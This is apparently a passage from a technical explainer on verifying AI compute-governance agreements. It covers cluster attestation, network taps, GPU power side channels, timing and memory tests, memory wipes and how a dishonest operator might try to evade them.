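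3. **What logic produced the report?** The firmware should match public source code and have no known flaws, and somebody should have compared sample chips with the published design.
4. **How did the data reach the monitor?** If it passed through a driver, a cable or the accelerator die, the assessor has to decide whether to trust that part too.
5. **Is this the chip that ran the job?** The chip should answer a fresh challenge with the registered key, and its memory, seals and other parts should match the records.
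6. **Are any reports missing?** A monitor that goes silent for an hour may be faulty, or the Prover may have used the hour to do something it didn't want recorded.
7. **Who has tried to break this monitor?** Tests on the same package by independent attackers count for much more than a certificate for a different product.
8. **How many monitors would the Prover have to defeat?** If the answer is one, the report needs support from other evidence. If it is several hundred, the price of each attack and the risk of being caught start to favour the Verifier.

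## Covering a whole cluster and using outside measurements

A trustworthy report still covers only one chip, and usually only part of what that chip did. The same cluster may contain chips without monitors, a monitored chip may run a hidden job between two snapshots, and the Prover may leave work off the list of operations that the monitor rechecks. The Verifier can look for all three from outside the chips by measuring their network traffic, the power they draw and how quickly they respond to queries about their memory.

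### Clusters with unmonitored chips

Baker and colleagues describe a Prover that combines compliant chips with chips that lack the required monitoring software in one cluster. The unmonitored chips can exchange data without logging it, and a dishonest host CPU can send a compliant chip instructions that never appear in a log. Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOPs uses 10,000 chips, and only 4,000 of them have the monitoring software. The certificates could all be genuine and still cover only 4 × 10^25 FLOPs.

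One remedy is for each compliant chip to require a Verifier-signed certificate from every chip it works with. Alternatively, the CPU that manages the cluster could list every chip's identity in the workload certificate, but then the Verifier would have to trust that CPU. The Prover might also swap a chip after it passes the check, so the chips would need to encrypt their connections or repeat the challenge periodically. In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed attesting which chips belong to a cluster as unsolved, particularly for machines that combine different kinds of devices or spread their parts over a network.

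O'Gara and colleagues suggest a physical limit instead. Manufacturers could build chips into fixed pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to anything outside it. Unmonitored chips outside the pod would then be little help with a large training run.

None of this reveals a separate group of unmonitored chips in the next room. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists places to hide chips at a declared data centre, including among the declared servers, in areas that supposedly contain no chips, and in secret rooms. Inspectors would have to find them by checking the building against its plans and searching for undeclared equipment.

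### Recording the traffic at the edge

A hidden job is of little use if its results can't leave the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting network taps, devices that copy passing data, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The taps send the Verifier only hashes of the traffic. As with other commitments, the Prover keeps the data and later has to produce randomly chosen pieces of it inside a secured facility. Computers there rerun the declared job and compare the results.

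Taps can record everything that crosses the edge of a data centre because much less data crosses it than moves through the memory inside. When a chatbot streams an answer, each token often travels in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting. At ten million tokens a second, that comes to 2 GB/s, or 173 TB a day. By comparison, one reference accelerator can read 8 TB from its memory every second.

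The Prover could try to hide data in unused header fields or in the timing of packets. The proposed device overwrites the unused fields with random numbers and evens out the timing. Both sides commit to a value before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two values so that neither side can control the random numbers. An optical splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier, so the Prover can check that only correct hashes leave. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

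Data might still leak out by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, leaking a 16 GB model would take four years, but leaking a thousand-word answer from it would take less than a minute.

Taps at the edge therefore make the results of undeclared work hard to remove from the cluster, but the Verifier would need taps inside the cluster to detect the work itself. Cankaya suggests drawing the monitored boundary around pods of a few hundred chips for inference, which keeps the fastest traffic inside each pod. Large training runs spread over many more chips, so either the boundary would have to surround the entire run or the taps would have to read the links between its servers. Baker and colleagues put the speed of those links at around 100 GB/s. A tap recording all the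 traffic at that speed would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to record only a sample.

### Measuring the current a GPU draws

A current sensor can monitor a GPU continuously, which helps cover the gaps between snapshots. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The weight update at the end of each training step was especially easy to recognise.

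*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also tests four ways to disguise training as inference. For each disguise, the classifier was trained on the other three, and it still caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases. For the fourth, a diluted form of LoRA (a light fine-tuning technique), detection fell to between 48% and 88%, but a second test that looked for individual weight updates restored it to at least 98%.

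Kimpson tried a different approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded an H200 while it was idle, while it read prompts and while it generated text, then fitted a model to those recordings alone. Anything that didn't resemble them counted as undeclared. To reduce false alarms, the monitor raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive measurement windows.

He then hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Across five kinds of disguise, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. By comparison, a chip that takes one snapshot every ten days has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of catching a four-minute episode.

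The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is a good result for one GPU, but the same rate on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate on a busy chip is also very uncertain, because the GPU was busy for only half an hour of that time.

The recordings of declared work are the easiest part to attack. The monitor uses one set of recordings to model normal activity and another to choose its alarm threshold. When Kimpson left idle time out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the mistake was obvious. When he left it out of only the first set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

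A dishonest Prover could cause the second kind of failure on purpose. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings hid training that shared the GPU with inference at full speed. Ordinary training still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time, so a test with an ordinary training job would not have exposed the sabotage. The Verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and also test the monitor with disguised training.

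The recordings also have to cover several days. With recordings from a single session, the detector flagged 29% of normal text generation on other days. The experiment used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights, and Kimpson had not tuned the disguises to fool the detector. A data centre serving many large models would need far more recordings.

### Estimating total computation from power

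The previous sections left open whether a chip whose declared work is less than it could have done was idle for the rest of the time. Power measurements can help answer this. In a simple version described by Baker and colleagues, the Verifier assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently, calculates how many chip-hours they needed, and compares this with the hours that the chips were active.

In the earlier example, 1,000 chips left 120,000 of their 720,000 chip-hours unexplained. Suppose each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and the declared jobs add up to 2.7 × 10^24 operations. That gap is then correct only if an efficient job uses 50% of a chip's maximum speed. If 42% was the best the Prover could do, the declared jobs explain almost all the chip-hours. Baker and colleagues report that real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, so a wrong assumption can conceal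 a large job or make an honest Prover look guilty.

Counting operations from power draw is also difficult, because the same chip uses different amounts of energy per operation for different jobs. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper bound on how much hidden computation a given power trace allows. Kimpson reports that the bound becomes much tighter when the Verifier can rerun the declared work and measure its power use. Random rechecks can therefore also establish how much power the declared operations should have needed.

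Where the meter is placed also matters. At roughly 1,000 watts per chip, the 314 chips in Shavit's example run would use only 0.3% as much power as 100,000 chips, so a meter for the whole building would probably miss them. Meters on individual servers would be more likely to detect them, but somebody would have to make, install and protect thousands of meters.

### Timing tests that need no trusted firmware

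The Verifier can also time the GPU on a difficult task. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests this for cases where the Verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU's firmware. Three of its tests use tasks that keep particular parts of the GPU busy: searching for a number with a suitable hash, performing a long sequence of calculations that can't run in parallel, and multiplying large matrices. If another program is using the same parts, the answers arrive later.

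These delays were visible when language models ran alongside the puzzles, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The timing indicates that something is competing for the GPU, but it doesn't identify the program. Running the puzzles continuously also used more power and slowed the legitimate model.

The fourth test checks where data is stored. The Verifier places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. At an unpredictable time, it sends a new random number, which the GPU must combine with the stored data to return a hash. Reading 60 GB takes 20 milliseconds at the H100's full memory speed but nearly a second over PCIe, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. In 550 measurements on an H100, the gap in response time between data in HBM and data in the host's memory was more than 350 milliseconds.

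This test could catch a Prover that moves data out of HBM to make room for something else. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-weight model that didn't fit beside the 60 GB block, part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower. The test barely slowed down models that did fit, because the GPU had to answer only about once a minute. Its main drawback is that it takes up 60 GB of memory.

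The test can use small rounding differences to detect that an answer came from a different type of GPU, but it can't distinguish one H100 from another. A Prover could therefore keep the random data on a spare H100 and run a hidden job on the one it was supposed to test. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation. They also set no pass mark and give no error rates, so their results are more a demonstration of the effect than a finished test.

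Finer timing might close this gap. Cankaya notes that reading ordinary server memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. A device close to the server could in principle measure the difference, but he knows of no demonstration with AI servers.

### Filling memory so that it holds nothing else

A snapshot that contains an approved model can still have a lot of unexplained space. The Verifier can fill the spare memory with data it chooses. If the Prover has to keep that data, it can't use the space for anything else.

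Suppose the reference accelerator serves an approved model with 16 GB of weights and needs another 40 GB for its cache of users' conversations. The Verifier fills the remaining 136 GB with random data and later asks for pieces from 50 random locations. To make room for a hidden 16 GB model, the Prover would have to delete almost 12% of the random data. The chance that all 50 requests miss the deleted part is about 0.2%.

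The Verifier can also fill all of the memory, which wipes whatever was there. Writing for the engineering company Amodo Design, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how this works:

1. The Verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The Prover uses the seed to calculate enough values to fill the machine. Each value is a hash that depends on earlier values.
3. The Verifier asks for the values at random locations and sets a strict time limit.

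The time limit prevents the Prover from discarding a value and recalculating it on request. With a one-millisecond limit, the test machine's CPU could calculate about 40,900 hashes, so the Verifier asks only for values that would take at least 65,536 to rebuild.

Preparing such values takes a lot of computation. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB with 4.4 billion values required more than 9 trillion hashes and would have taken about 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller pieces made the process much faster. From measurements on a server with H200s, samdorey estimates that wiping a GB200 compute tray (one server in a rack of Blackwell GPUs) would take about 43 minutes without persistent storage.

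Including the disks increases this to about 24 hours. The test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, but it slowed after the first 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB/s over a full terabyte. Writing to several disks at once might help. If the Verifier wiped every tray once every ten days, the shorter procedure would take 0.3% of each tray's time and the longer one 10%, which is a strong reason to keep disks out of the trays.

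Wiping works best alongside network taps. A hidden training run needs to keep its weights from one day to the next. If the Verifier wipes the entire cluster at once and the taps prevent the Prover from sending the weights elsewhere, the run has to start again. Wiping one machine at a time would be much less effective, because the Prover could move the weights to a machine that had not been wiped yet.

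A small part of each machine's memory has to hold the software that carries out the wipe. The target is to keep this part below 1 GiB. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs with four in each tray would have 2,500 of these unwiped parts, totaling up to 2.7 TB. That much memory could hold the 16-bit weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, which take up 0.81 TB. The Verifier would therefore also have to check the unwiped memory, or replace the software in it after the wipe.

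### When the snapshot and the current disagree

Suppose the Prover declares that chip 4417 is serving an approved model. The current monitor raises an alarm that lasts from 13:55 to 14:20. The memory monitor's snapshot at 14:03 contains the approved weights and a normal cache, with no trace of training.

An alarm of this length is unlikely to be random noise. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for less than 0.1% of the time when the chip was idle, but for nearly all of the time when it ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. An alarm means that the current didn't match the declared work, and the mismatch may or may not involve training. Each possible explanation implies something that the Verifier can check.

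| Explanation | What the Verifier should find next |
|---|---|
| The recordings left out a declared task, such as reading very long prompts | Rerunning the same requests sets off the alarm again |
| The chip ran harmless undeclared work, such as a hardware test | The launch log contains unfamiliar kernels, and running the program that the Prover names reproduces the current pattern |
| The Prover trained a model and moved it out before the snapshot | The current trace has a break around 14:03, with bursts of memory traffic on both sides |
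| A small job ran from the GPU's caches | The alarm continued on both sides of the snapshot with no such bursts, and there was too little memory traffic to explain the current |
| The snapshot came from another chip | Chip 4417 fails a fresh identity challenge, or random data that the Verifier loads onto it is missing from the next snapshot |
| The current sensor is faulty | The false readings follow the sensor when an inspector moves it to another chip |

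The Verifier could first rerun the logged requests on chip 4417 while inspectors control its software. If the alarm returns, the recordings are probably incomplete and the Prover is probably innocent. If it doesn't, the Verifier could fill the chip's spare memory with random data and wait for the next alarm. A Prover that was moving a hidden model in and out would then have to delete some of that data to make room for it.

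Conversely, a snapshot may contain a forbidden model while the current looks normal. The weights may be left over from an earlier job, or the monitor may have been trained on recordings that already included the forbidden work. Repeating the declared job under supervision would help here too, because in the second case a recording of that job alone should differ from the original.

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation without implying a violation. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how much the Prover must disclose at each stage, with a procedure that reliably determines whether a technical fault or deliberate cheating caused the alarm. Nobody has worked out such a procedure for AI chips.

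### The case for staying outside the chip

Cankaya thinks researchers should put much less effort into building processors that two rival states can both trust. New accelerators take years to develop, but he wants a system that operators could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. A new chip might also contain a backdoor that nobody can find. Researchers have demonstrated one that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon, leaving the circuit's layout intact.

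In his design, each side uses its own chip, so the two sides don't need to share a trusted one. Both sides' chips examine the same evidence, and a result leaves the secured facility only if they agree. The parts that both sides must trust are simple, such as an optical splitter made by fusing two glass fibres, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

This approach still depends heavily on physical security. Somebody has to watch who enters the data centre, guard the cables, and look for hidden transmitters. A Prover that could run one unmonitored fibre out of the building would defeat the taps without breaking any cryptography.

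Baker and colleagues also see advantages in separate devices, but they point out that measurements taken outside the chip are only indirect evidence of what happened inside it. Encrypted traffic captured by a tap can't be read without the keys, and a power trace doesn't contain the model's weights. They therefore think outside measurements are best suited to agreements that would still work if a small share of computing went undeclared. That share becomes more dangerous as developers learn to train capable models with less computation. Even now, a 1% error across 100,000 chips could hide 1,000 of them, three times as many as Shavit's example run would need.
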